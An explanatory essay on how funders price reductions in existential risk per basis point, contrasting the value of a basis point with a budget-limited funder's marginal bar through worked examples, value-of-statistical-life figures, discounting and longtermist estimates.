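# What a funder will pay to reduce existential risk, and what the reduction is worth

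## What does it mean to put a price on a basis point of existential risk?

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential. A few foundations and a larger number of individual donors fund work to reduce it, for instance on pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence. They cannot fund everything, so some have tried to say how much they would pay for a given reduction in risk. The usual unit is the basis point, a term from finance for one hundredth of a percentage point (0.01%, or 1 in 10,000). A project that lowers existential risk from 3% to 2.99% reduces it by one basis point.

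*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (Nuño Sempere, 2026) lists prices of about $5 million, $100 million, $20 billion and $70 billion for reducing existential risk by one basis point, so the highest is more than ten thousand times the lowest. The people who proposed these prices largely agree on how bad extinction would be, and both the lowest and the highest come from Sempere, some years apart.

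Much of the gap arises because the four figures answer different questions. The $70 billion figure takes what charities pay to save a life today and scales it up to everyone. The $20 billion figure is a price at which reducing existential risk would still beat giving to global health. The $100 million figure is a gut judgement about which available projects deserve money, and the $5 million figure comes from dividing all the money in the field by all the removable risk. Sempere compares this to buying headphones. Sempere estimates having gained between $6,000 and $100,000 of benefit from good headphones, yet excellent ones cost less than $500. Both numbers can describe what headphones are worth to a buyer, but only the price helps the buyer decide what to pay.

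### Which catastrophe, and which hundredth of a percent

The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This covers extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes (Michael Aird, *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, 2020). Such a broad definition makes pricing difficult, because a basis point of permanent dictatorship may not be as bad as a basis point of extinction, and a buyer could reasonably pay more for one than for the other. Sempere and the philosopher David Thorstad avoid this difficulty by including only extinction in their calculations. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) also gives the clearest account of the units, separating two pairs of ideas that a phrase like "a 0.01% reduction" conflates.

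A reduction in risk can be relative or absolute. A relative reduction removes a fraction f of the starting risk r, leaving (1 − f) × r, while an absolute reduction subtracts f from r, leaving r − f. A "20% reduction" can therefore mean a relative fall from 10% to 8% or an absolute fall from 30% to 10%. Basis points of existential risk measure absolute reductions. A relative reduction multiplied by the starting risk gives the absolute reduction.

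The difference matters for the bill. Ord puts the total risk over the next hundred years at about one in six, or 1,667 basis points. A relative cut of 0.01% in that total removes only a sixth of a basis point, so a donor who pays $100 million for it has paid at a rate of $600 million per basis point. The confusion is a live one. When the researcher Linch Zhang proposed a new fund for projects of this kind, in *.01% Fund* (2022), a reader had to ask whether the name meant percentage points. (It did.)

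The same multiplication limits what work on a small risk can achieve. Ord gives asteroids about a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century. Eliminating that risk would lower the total by 0.0001 percentage points, or a hundredth of a basis point, which some writers call a microdoom. Ord's figure for climate change is about 1 in 1,000, so work on it could remove at most ten basis points.

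Strictly, even these ceilings are a little too high, because a world that escapes one danger may still fall to another. A commenter on Zhang's proposal gave the extreme case of a project that removes a 1% risk entirely. If there are no other dangers, total risk drops from 1% to 0%, a gain of 100 basis points. If other, independent dangers already add up to 99%, the total drops from 99.01% to 99%, a gain of only one basis point. In general, removing a risk b when the other, independent risks come to n lowers the total by b × (1 − n). At Ord's level of risk, this correction lowers the ceilings by about a sixth at most, which is small beside the other uncertainties. For someone who thinks doom is nearly certain, it lowers them by most of their value.

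Thorstad also distinguishes period risk from cumulative risk. Period risk is the chance of catastrophe within one stretch of time, usually a century. Cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over the whole future, or some very long part of it. If the risk is r in every century, the cumulative risk over N centuries is 1 − (1 − r)^N, which approaches 1 as N grows for any r above zero.

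The long-run effect of removing a basis point of risk this century depends on the risk in later centuries. Let S be the chance that humanity survives all the later centuries, given that it survives this one. Removing one basis point from this century's risk adds S basis points to the chance of surviving throughout. If the present danger soon passes and S is 90%, the gain is 0.9 basis points. If the risk stays at one in six per century, S is about 16% over the following ten centuries and about 1 in 80 million over the following hundred, so removing a basis point now does almost nothing for the distant future.

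Conversely, lowering cumulative risk by one basis point can require an enormous reduction in the risk per century. Thorstad considers a future of a billion years, or ten million centuries. For humanity to have even a 1-in-10,000 chance of lasting that long at a constant level of risk, the risk per century has to stay below roughly one in a million, about 180,000 times lower than Ord's estimate for this century. A price per basis point therefore means little unless the period is specified. Most published prices seem to be for an absolute reduction in risk over the next hundred years, though this isn't always stated.

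### Cost, value and bar

Three different quantities go by the name of "the price of a basis point".

A project's cost per basis point is its total cost divided by the number of basis points it removes in expectation. Zhang included people's working time in the cost, as well as cash. Suppose a $10 million project has a one in ten chance of removing a full basis point and otherwise achieves nothing. It removes a tenth of a basis point in expectation, so its cost per basis point is $100 million.

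The value of a basis point of risk reduction is the good it does, which one can express in dollars given an exchange rate between lives and money. It doesn't depend on who is paying or how much money they have.

A funder's bar is the highest cost per unit of good that it accepts at its present budget. A funder with a bar of $100 million per basis point turns away a project that costs $300 million per basis point, even if it believes a basis point is worth many billions, because the same $300 million would buy three basis points elsewhere.

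Bars concern the next dollar, not the average one, or in economists' language they are marginal. Suppose a funder pays for the best projects first:

- The first $100 million removes two basis points, at $50 million each.
- The second $100 million removes one basis point, at $100 million.
- The third $100 million removes half a basis point, at a rate of $200 million.

The average cost over the whole $300 million is about $86 million per basis point, but the marginal cost has reached $200 million, and another donor should expect to pay at least that. People easily confuse the two. One reader of Zhang's proposal multiplied its upper price of $1 billion per basis point by a hundred and objected that $100 billion for one percentage point looked like a bad buy. Zhang replied that average and marginal benefit differ. A funder willing to pay up to $1 billion for the last basis point has normally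 bought the earlier ones for much less.

Some funders state their bars as good done per dollar instead of dollars per unit of good. A higher bar then means a lower maximum price, so a funder that "lowers its bar" has become willing to pay more. Coefficient Giving, a large American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, states its bar this way for grants in global health and wellbeing. Its unit, as Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* explains, is the benefit of giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year, and it values a year of healthy life at about 100,000 of these units. At a bar of 2,000x, a grant must produce 2,000 units per dollar, so the funder will pay up to 100,000 / 2,000 = $50 for a healthy year. At 1,000x, the bar announced in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it will pay up to $100.

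Different funders' multiples also can't be compared directly. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2026) lowered its threshold from 8 to 6 times its benchmark. That 6x is a stricter standard than Coefficient Giving's 1,000x, which Coefficient Giving estimates is roughly 4.5x in GiveWell's units.

### Where the question came from

In November 2021, Zhang asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people working out how to do the most good with their money and careers, how much the movement should be willing to pay to avert 0.01% of existential risk. Zhang imagined the payer as a large, sympathetic foundation with cash available, and tentatively answered $100 million, or a few times that for urgent work.

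Zhang asked for a price because organisations that research which problems deserve attention, such as Rethink Priorities, where Zhang worked, have to choose their topics before they know what the projects will look like. An accepted price lets them rule out some topics early. At $100 million per basis point, eliminating Ord's asteroid risk is worth at most $1 million, and eliminating the existential risk from climate change at most $1 billion. If nobody can think of an asteroid project that costs less than $1 million, there is little point in studying asteroid projects, at least for the sake of the long-term future. At $20 billion per basis point, the limit for asteroids rises to $200 million, which brings many projects back into consideration. A research team that uses an estimate of what risk reduction is worth to set the most a project may cost will therefore spend time on risks that no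 funder with a limited budget would pay to reduce.

The next year, Zhang proposed a fund that would apply the same idea to grants. It would give $30,000 to $10 million in early funding to projects that, if everything went well, could remove more than a basis point of risk at a cost of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point. Zhang complained that funding applications at the time rarely explained clearly how the projects would reduce the risk, and never estimated by how much. Some months later, Zhang had no real plans to launch the fund.

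### Every figure for risk removed is a judgement

A project's cost is easy to record, but the existential risk it removes can't be measured directly. A trial would need many copies of the world, some with the project and some without, and a count of how many in each group ended in catastrophe. Sempere considers the closest substitutes, such as checking for an intermediate effect, like whether lobbying gets a law passed, or comparing people who narrowly won a place on a research fellowship with people who narrowly missed one. These provide little evidence, because most projects in the field are one of a kind and the samples are tiny. The remaining option is to write down the steps by which a project might help, guess the chance of each, and multiply them. Sempere calls this subjective estimation and warns that it may convince nobody else, and that if you push it far enough you may stop trusting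 the results yourself.

Funders use the same method in fields with far better data. Coefficient Giving describes a $350,000 grant to a team developing a cheap scanner that detects lead in paint. Staff estimated the chances that the scanner would pass validation, that national regulators would use it, and that lead in paint would then fall. They arrived at a 0.16% cut in the world's lead burden, or about 23,000 healthy years. Those estimates are also guesses, but people can later check whether regulators adopted the scanner and test the paint for lead. Survival would not show whether a grant had removed a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction, because a world that was never going to go extinct would look the same.

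The number of basis points a project removes depends on the starting risk, which is uncertain. Zhang gives an illustrative calculation for a large engineering project: if a danger carries a 3% chance of catastrophe and the project would eliminate 5% of that risk, the reduction is 15 basis points. Ord says that each estimate in his table of risks could easily be three times too high or too low. If the 3% is off by that much, the project could remove anywhere from 5 to 45 basis points, even if the 5% is right. Aird finds a factor of three surprisingly confident for this subject and suspects that even the order of magnitude is often in doubt.

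If a fund rewards large claims of risk removed, the winning applications will tend to be those that overestimate most. Zhang conceded that such a fund might pay for projects that together claimed to save ten Earths, but thought the worry was overstated. Zhang argued that assessors would get better at spotting weak models, that later funders could be more sceptical before the large sums went out, and that applicants who argue in words also exaggerate but give no number that anyone can check.

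## How much is a basis point of risk reduction worth?

A project that removes one basis point of extinction risk saves about 800,000 lives in expectation, counting only the 8 billion or so people alive today. The dollar value of that reduction depends on how much money a life is worth and whether people who might live later count. The estimates below run from $65 billion, for Americans alone on pessimistic assumptions, to $100 trillion, and some philosophers' figures are far higher.

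### Present lives at government prices

Governments already put a dollar figure on saving lives when they decide, for example, whether a car safety rule is worth its cost. This figure, called the value of a statistical life, is scaled up from what people pay for small reductions in risk. It isn't what anyone would pay to escape certain death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. Economists estimate such payments by asking people, or by looking at how much extra employers pay for dangerous work and how much buyers spend on smoke alarms and bike helmets.

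The economist Charles Jones uses this round figure of $10 million in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He points out that it makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. A basis point is a hundredth of that risk, so avoiding it is worth $1,000 a person, or $340 billion for a US population of 340 million.

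Ten million dollars per statistical life is now on the low side. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million in 2012. The department adjusts the figure for prices and incomes. At $14.2 million per life, a basis point of risk reduction would be worth about $480 billion to Americans.

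In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency stopped putting a dollar value on the lives that its rules on fine particles and ozone would save, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, reports that the agency said the dollar figures implied more certainty than was justified. Whether or not that reason is sound for air pollution, it applies more strongly to existential risk, where the number of lives saved is itself a guess.

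The $1,000 figure applies only to Americans and only to small risks. Extending it to all 8 billion people would give $8 trillion, but people in poorer countries can't pay as much for safety, so a figure based on what they would pay would be lower. The $1,000 figure doesn't hold for large risks because $10 million is about 180 years of average American consumption, more than an average American could pay even to avoid certain death.

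### How much spending would that justify?

The value of a basis point doesn't settle how much a country should spend, because that also depends on how many basis points the money buys. Jones's model combines the two. A typical person divides income between consumption c and safety spending x, so as to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction at the end of the period, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β is the discount factor applied to that value because it comes later. The person should keep spending on safety until the last dollar does as much good by lowering the risk as it would if consumed.

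The answer then depends on how quickly spending lowers the risk, which Jones has to assume. In the baseline case, the risk from AI is 1% over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the US should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for a decade, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is only 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Counting one future generation raises the baseline share to 29.5%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions, and the best share averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. In an interview with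 Gilson (2026), Jones put the right amount at 1% of GDP or more, which is at least $310 billion a year.

However, the baseline result doesn't fit the $10 million that it starts from. Ten years at 15.8% adds up to 1.58 years of income, or about $88,000 a person at the consumption figure that Jones uses. That money lowers the risk by 33 basis points, which at $1,000 each are worth $33,000 a person. The discrepancy seems to come from the units in the March 2025 draft. The model's period lasts ten years, so giving up a share of income means giving it up for ten years, but the draft weighs this sacrifice against a value of life measured in single years of consumption. (Jones's slides from August 2025 have the same numbers.)

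With both sides measured in years, the first dollar of safety spending in the baseline case buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best amount to spend is nothing. At a starting risk of 5%, the lower end of the median answers in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the first dollar buys about $2.10 worth, and the best amount is around 8% of GDP a year. So a very large budget can make sense, but only if the risk is higher or the projects are more effective than the baseline assumes. A basis point is worth the same in both cases. At $340 billion per basis point, the $100 billion that Jones calls straightforward to justify is well spent if it removes about 0.3 of a basis point.

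In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) set aside effectiveness and ask what a society would pay for complete safety. They find that even at the low end of AI experts' risk estimates, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the risk. This is the most that complete safety would be worth paying for, but it doesn't show that safety can be bought at that price.

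### A list of projects instead of a model

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley work from actual proposals. They consider global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people, so a basis point of catastrophe risk is not quite a basis point of existential risk. Using Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over the next decade.

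Most of the money in their package would go towards defending against pandemics. About $176 billion over ten years would pay for the Biden administration's biodefence plans, including prototype vaccines and better protective equipment. Another $122 billion would build and run a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network for detecting new pathogens in wastewater and waterways. They allow up to $10 billion each for reducing nuclear risk, for instance by taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and for research on AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, and they use $400 billion to be safe.

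They believe that the package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or ten basis points. The benefit to Americans then follows in four steps:

- A catastrophe that kills 5 billion out of 9 billion people kills each American with a probability of at least 5/9, so each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
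- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range at the time, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit is about $65 billion per basis point, against a cost of $40 billion per basis point. This benefit is a fifth of the figure based on Jones's $10 million a life because Shulman and Thornley use a lower value of life, assume that four ninths of people survive, and discount the result. Under assumptions they find more reasonable (a risk reduction of 50 basis points, $11.8 million a life and a 3% discount rate), the total benefit rises to about $8 trillion, or $160 billion per basis point, and the package is worth 20 times its cost.

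The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce risk by ten basis points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to picture a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and meeting it would mean removing only about a twentieth of the risk they start from. But on their cautious assumptions, the package costs more than it is worth if it removes fewer than about six basis points, and no one can observe the difference between six and ten. Valuing each year of life at $100,000, which is closer to the thresholds health services use, also lowers the benefit to $412 billion, barely above the cost.

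None of this counts future generations for their own sake. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans alive today, and their share alone, $517 billion, exceeds the cost. Both writers are sympathetic to longtermism, the view that how humanity's long-term future goes is a particularly important moral concern, but they leave future generations out for two reasons. Many people don't accept that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. And a government that did accept it would have to adopt policies far more extreme than its voters would support. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay scientists large salaries not to develop even slightly risky technologies, or to build underground colonies whose residents have no contact with the outside world.

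Shulman and Thornley argue that leaving future people out of the analysis makes little difference to safety in practice, because the best projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test without counting them, and each project leaves less risk for the others to remove. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting to spread and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, for a total risk of 1%. Halving either chance removes 50 basis points, but halving the other afterwards removes only 25. For the few projects that help mainly future people, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild, Shulman and Thornley would base spending on how much citizens are willing to pay to help future generations. At $5 per American per year, that would fund $1.65 billion of refuges annually.

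This argument is about what democracies should buy, and it does not settle how much good a basis point of risk reduction does. If future people matter, that good is worth more than $65 billion or $340 billion, whether or not voters want to pay for it.

### Future people at a discount

One way to include future people without letting them overwhelm everything else is to count each year a little less than the year before. Answering Zhang's question in 2021, Sempere suggested a formula. Let N be a constant world population, X the value of a year of one person's life and d the discount rate. This year is worth N × X, next year (1 − d) times as much, and so on. The whole series adds up to N × X / d, so a basis point of it is worth

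0.0001 × N × X / d

With 10 billion people, $10,000 per year of life and a 3% discount rate, a year of humanity is worth $100 trillion, the whole future is worth about $3,300 trillion, and a basis point of risk reduction is worth $333 billion. Changing only the discount rate, to 0.01%, makes the future worth $1,000,000 trillion and a basis point worth $100 trillion, 300 times as much.

The $333 billion is very close to the $340 billion from Jones's value of life only by coincidence. Jones's $10 million spread over 40 remaining years is $250,000 a year, 25 times Sempere's $10,000, but Sempere counts about 30 times as many people. At 3%, half of the formula's total comes from the next 23 years and 95% from the next century, so most of the value lies in the lives of people already born and their children. At 0.01%, reaching half takes almost 7,000 years.

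The choice of d therefore matters more than anything else in the formula, and d can stand for two different things. One is caring less about people because they live later. Philosophers mostly object to this, and Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley hold in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* that when an event happens doesn't affect its moral importance. The other is the chance that humanity won't survive to benefit. Someone who doesn't discount future people, but expects Ord's one-in-six risk to recur every century, should use a rate of about 0.18% a year, which makes a basis point worth about $5.5 trillion.

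Governments also discount because money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere, but they have not settled on a rate. Under US guidance from 2003, agencies were to use both 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision dropped the 7% rate and set rates that start at 2% and fall to 1.1% for effects about 150 years away, according to The National Law Review. The White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Discounting divides the value of a benefit 100 years away by about 7 at a 2% rate, and by almost 870 at 7%.

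### Future people in full

Without a discount, the value of a basis point depends on how many people there could be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), supposes that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years. That makes about 10^16 lives, so a basis point is worth a trillion of them. Bostrom considers this conservative because it leaves out other planets and minds that run on computers.

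*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) uses three estimates of the expected number of future lives: a main estimate of 10^24, a low one of 10^18 and a most restricted one of 10^14. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper derives the last from only a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years at ten billion lives per century. On that estimate, a basis point of risk reduction is worth 10 billion lives, more than the number of people now alive. At $10 million per life, that would be $100,000 trillion. No one could pay that much, and the figure is useful only for comparing one way of doing good with another.

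Almost all of these lives belong to people who will never exist if humanity dies out. Bostrom openly assumes that a life has the same value whether or not the person already exists. Many people reject this. They think that extinction would be terrible for those who die in it, but that nobody loses anything by never being born. If they are right, a basis point is worth the 800,000 present lives and little more. *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'* (Southan, 2022) describes Greaves and MacAskill's reply that one can also help the far future by making life better for people who will exist anyway. This may rescue longtermism, but it doesn't support these valuations, because preventing extinction helps the far future mainly by allowing future people to exist.

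Popular opinion doesn't settle the matter. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than today.

Someone who gives only a 1% chance to the view that future people count in full would still value a basis point at 100 million lives on the restricted estimate, over a hundred times the number of present lives it is expected to save. But the result then depends almost entirely on a small probability of an enormous number, which many people find suspicious. The same is true of the main estimate, since nearly all of it comes from the 0.01% chance Greaves and MacAskill give to humanity filling the Milky Way, which contributes 10^32 expected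 lives. They answer that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain that humans will never settle space, and they offer the smaller estimates to readers who aren't convinced.

The smaller estimates do change some conclusions. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids would add 300,000 future lives on the main estimate, 0.3 on the low one and 0.00003 on the restricted one. The same $100 spent on bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 lives now. So on the restricted estimate bednets save far more lives, and the case for asteroid work depends on some chance of space settlement or digital minds. Greaves and MacAskill accept that their argument may depend on how they treat very small probabilities. This concern applies less to a whole basis point of risk reduction, since 1 in 10,000 is about the size of risk that economists use to work out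 the value of a statistical life. It applies more to estimates of the size of the future, and to donors whose gifts remove only a millionth of a basis point.

If existential risk stayed at one in six per century, even the restricted estimate would fall from 10 billion future lives per basis point to 5 million. Humanity would last only about five more centuries after this one on average, with ten billion lives in each.

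Finally, the future might not be good. Greaves and MacAskill assume that people's lives will, on average, be well worth living. Suppose instead that there is a 60% chance of a good future and a 40% chance of one that is as bad as the good one is good. Survival is then worth only a fifth as much as if a good future were certain. A fifth of 10 billion lives is still 2 billion, so such doubts make little practical difference unless they make the bad future more likely than the good one, in which case preventing extinction does harm by this measure. Distinguishing between risks partly answers this concern, because work that makes a permanent dystopia less likely has value even for a pessimist, while work that only prevents extinction may not.

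### The $3.5 billion figure

In the discussion of Zhang's question, a reader proposed a much more modest calculation. With 7 billion people alive, a basis point of extinction risk means 700,000 expected deaths. The best charities can save a life for about $5,000. The reader multiplied the two to get $3.5 billion and suggested that one should be willing to pay this much even without much concern for future people.

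This calculation multiplies lives by dollars per life, as the others do. It covers the whole world, yet its result is about a hundredth of what Jones's $10 million implies for the US alone, because $5,000 is the cost of saving a life elsewhere, not the value of that life. If a $5 net saves a child from malaria, the child's survival is worth far more than $5 to the parents.

At $10 million a life, the same 700,000 lives would be worth $7 trillion. The $3.5 billion is instead the price above which a donor would save more present lives by giving to malaria charities. The figure is based on a comparison between two things the donor could buy, so it would double to $7 billion if bednets became twice as expensive, even though extinction would be no worse.

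## Why does a funder with limited money refuse to pay what a basis point is worth?

A funder can believe that a basis point is worth billions of dollars and still be right to refuse to pay $100 million for one. Suppose five projects would each remove 10 basis points of existential risk, at costs of $100 million, $300 million, $1 billion, $3 billion and $10 billion. Suppose also that a basis point is worth $5 billion (an arbitrary round number), so each project would do $50 billion of good.

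Even the dearest project is worth five times its cost, so a funder with enough money should buy all five. A funder with less should start with the cheapest and carry on until the money runs out:

| Budget | Projects it pays for | Basis points removed | Bar, per basis point | Good done by the last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400 million | $100 million and $300 million | 20 | $30 million | $167 |
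| $1.4 billion | those and the $1 billion project | 30 | $100 million | $50 |
| $4.4 billion | those and the $3 billion project | 40 | $300 million | $17 |
| $14.4 billion | all five | 50 | $1 billion | $5 |

Dividing $5 billion by the bar gives the last column.

With $400 million, the funder turns down the $1 billion project, even though it is worth fifty times its cost. The funder can't afford the whole project, and it should also refuse to pay for a part. Suppose the project's managers ask for only $100 million, to remove one basis point. That money would have to come from the two projects the funder already supports. Taking it from the $300 million project would mean giving up 3.3 basis points, worth about $17 billion, to gain one worth $5 billion.

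Comparing each project's cost with its worth would not help a funder choose, because all five projects are worth more than they cost. A funder that accepted anything below $5 billion per basis point would end up paying for whichever project applied first. If that were the $10 billion project, $400 million would cover 4% of it and remove 0.4 basis points. The funder could report $2 billion of good, five times what it spent, but the same money could have removed 20 basis points, fifty times as much. Splitting the money equally among the five projects would remove about 12 basis points.

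From the top row to the bottom, the budget grows 36-fold and the most a funder will pay for a basis point grows 33-fold, from $30 million to $1 billion. The value of a basis point stays at $5 billion, and all four funders agree about how bad extinction would be.

Sempere's headphones example partly explains this. Sempere would have bought the headphones for $6,000 had there been no other option, but would refuse to pay that much when another shop sells them for less than $500. A millionaire would refuse too, since nobody has much need for a second pair. A funder, however, wants as many basis points as it can get. After buying the cheap ones, it should buy more expensive ones if it has the money, so the most it will pay depends on its budget. It is more like a shopper who has $500 left for the month and doesn't buy the headphones, even though they are a bargain at that price, because the shopper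 needs the money for food.

### Deriving the bar

Write c_i for what project i costs per basis point and x_i for what the funder spends on it. That spending removes x_i / c_i basis points. If each basis point is worth v, the funder wants to make

v × (x_1/c_1 + x_2/c_2 + …)

as large as possible, without spending more than its budget B in total or more on any project than the project can use.

Now move one dollar from project j to project i. The good done changes by

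v × (1/c_i − 1/c_j)

which is positive whenever project i is cheaper per basis point. The funder should go on moving money until no such move remains. At that point, no project it turns down is cheaper than one it pays for. The value v multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how much a move gains, but not whether the move gains anything.

Call the total reduction that the funder achieves in this way R(B). This is the returns curve. Its slope, R'(B), is the fraction of a basis point that one more dollar removes, so a basis point at that stage costs 1/R'(B), and this is the bar. The good that one more dollar does is v × R'(B). Economists call this the shadow price of the budget, because it measures what a dollar is worth to the funder even though no market quotes it. Putting the two together:

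shadow price = v × R'(B) = v / bar

The value of a basis point divided by the bar is therefore the good done by one more dollar.

With $300 million, for instance, the funder pays for all of the $100 million project and two thirds of the $300 million one. Another dollar would remove one thirty-millionth of a basis point, so the bar is $30 million per basis point and the shadow price is about $167 of good per dollar. With $500 million, the next dollar would go to the $1 billion project, so the bar is $100 million and the shadow price is $50.

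Each budget in the table is just enough to finish one project before starting the next, so the slope has two values there. At $400 million, losing a dollar would cut the good a funder does by $167, while gaining a dollar would add only $50. The bar for any new applicant is still $30 million per basis point. A project that costs $60 million per basis point shouldn't be funded, because its money would have to come from one that costs $30 million.

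Disagreements about future people can therefore change the value of a basis point by a factor of a thousand or more without changing which grants the funder should make. Suppose an argument persuades the funder that a basis point is worth $500 billion instead of $5 billion. At a budget of $300 million, the shadow price rises a hundredfold, to almost $17,000 of good per dollar, which gives the funder a far stronger reason to raise money. But the bar stays at $30 million, so the funder has no reason to change its grants.

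You also can't infer how much a funder values humanity's survival from its bar. A funder with a bar of $30 million per basis point thinks it can get basis points elsewhere at that price. Multiplying the bar by ten thousand basis points gives $300 billion, but the funder doesn't think that humanity's survival is worth $300 billion.

One answer to Zhang's 2021 question estimated the bar this way. The respondent considered a basis point to be worth many times the world's annual output, but set that aside and asked how much the risk would rise if the effective altruism movement lost some of what the respondent took to be its $50 billion. The respondent guessed that the risk over the next century would be 10% with all the money and 10.13% if $2 billion disappeared. On those figures, the last $2 billion removes 13 basis points, so the respondent would pay about $154 million for one. This price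 is sensitive to small changes in the guesses, and would have been $100 million if the second guess had been 10.2%, but the method is at least an attempt to estimate 1/R'(B).

In *Stop asking “how good is this” to decide between donation opportunities*, a donation adviser applies the same logic to individual donors. The adviser argues that a project's total value matters to grantmakers, who do good by finding projects worth much more than they cost, but not to a marginal donor. The adviser's bar for each 1% improvement in the future is about $700 million for direct political donations in the United States and $3 billion for donations to tax-exempt charities. The improvement is equally good either way, yet the accepted price differs more than fourfold. One likely reason is that American charities may not spend money on election campaigns, so the two kinds of project draw on partly separate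 pools of money, each with its own shadow price.

### The critical ratio

The rule is much older than the debate about existential risk. Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973), in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*, set it out for a government agency with a fixed budget and more good projects than it can pay for. They called the solution well known, but they stated its conditions and explained what the cutoff means.

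In their example, an agency has 70 units of money and a choice of five projects. It ranks them by net benefit per unit of money and works down the list:

| Project | Net benefit | Money used | Ratio | Net benefit minus 2 × money used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 40 | 2.5 | 20 |
| 2 | 60 | 30 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 1.0 | −20 |
| 5 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | −50 |

The agency spends 50 units on projects 4 and 3 and the remaining 20 on two thirds of project 2, for a total benefit of 180. It turns down projects 1 and 5, although both would do some good. The cutoff, which Weinstein and Zeckhauser call the critical ratio, is 2.0 units of benefit per unit of money, rather than an amount of money per unit of benefit.

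They show that the critical ratio is also the shadow price of the budget. The agency could ignore its budget limit, subtract 2 units of benefit from each project for every unit of money the project uses, and accept the projects with benefit left over. The last column shows the results of this calculation, which selects the same projects. Staff who know the shadow price can therefore assess one application without seeing the others. In the existential risk example with $400 million, each dollar taken from the projects already chosen means losing up to $167 of good. At that rate, funding the $1 billion project would mean losing $167 billion of good to gain $50 billion.

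The same mathematics applies to a standard problem in statistics. A researcher designing a test has to decide which results will count as evidence of an effect. Each result that counts makes the test more likely to detect a real effect, but also more likely to raise a false alarm. The statisticians Neyman and Pearson had proved decades earlier that the researcher should add results in order of the ratio of the first increase to the second, highest first, until the test reaches the permitted rate of false alarms, which acts as the budget.

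Weinstein and Zeckhauser assume that the agency can buy any fraction of a project and that half the money buys half the benefit. If it can only buy whole projects, buying those with the lowest cost per basis point first can leave some money unspent because it is too little for the next project. They also assume that projects are independent, which is often false for work on existential risk because several projects may guard against the same danger. Suppose that the $100 million and $300 million projects both protect against the same pandemics, and that the second removes only 2 basis points instead of 10 once the first is in place. The second project then costs $150 million per basis point, more than the $1 billion project, which costs $100 million per basis point. A funder with $400 million should now pay for the $100 million project and 30% of the $1 billion one, which together remove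 13 basis points instead of 12.

Projects can also depend on each other in the opposite way. A network that detects new pathogens may achieve little unless someone is ready to respond to its warnings. If neither the network nor the response works alone, the funder has to treat them as one project, with one cost and one effect.

Finally, the funder may be short of something other than money. Sempere mentions this complication in a footnote, and several people in the 2021 discussion thought that the movement was short of capable staff. The same rule then applies to the scarce resource. Suppose the funder has $1.4 billion, enough to pay for the three cheapest projects, but only 60 specialists to run them. The $100 million project needs 50 specialists, the $300 million project 10 and the $1 billion project 20. The funder should then rank the projects by basis points per specialist, which puts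 the $100 million project last, although it ranked first by basis points per dollar. It should fully staff the other two and give the remaining 30 specialists to the $100 million project, which can then run at 60% of its size.

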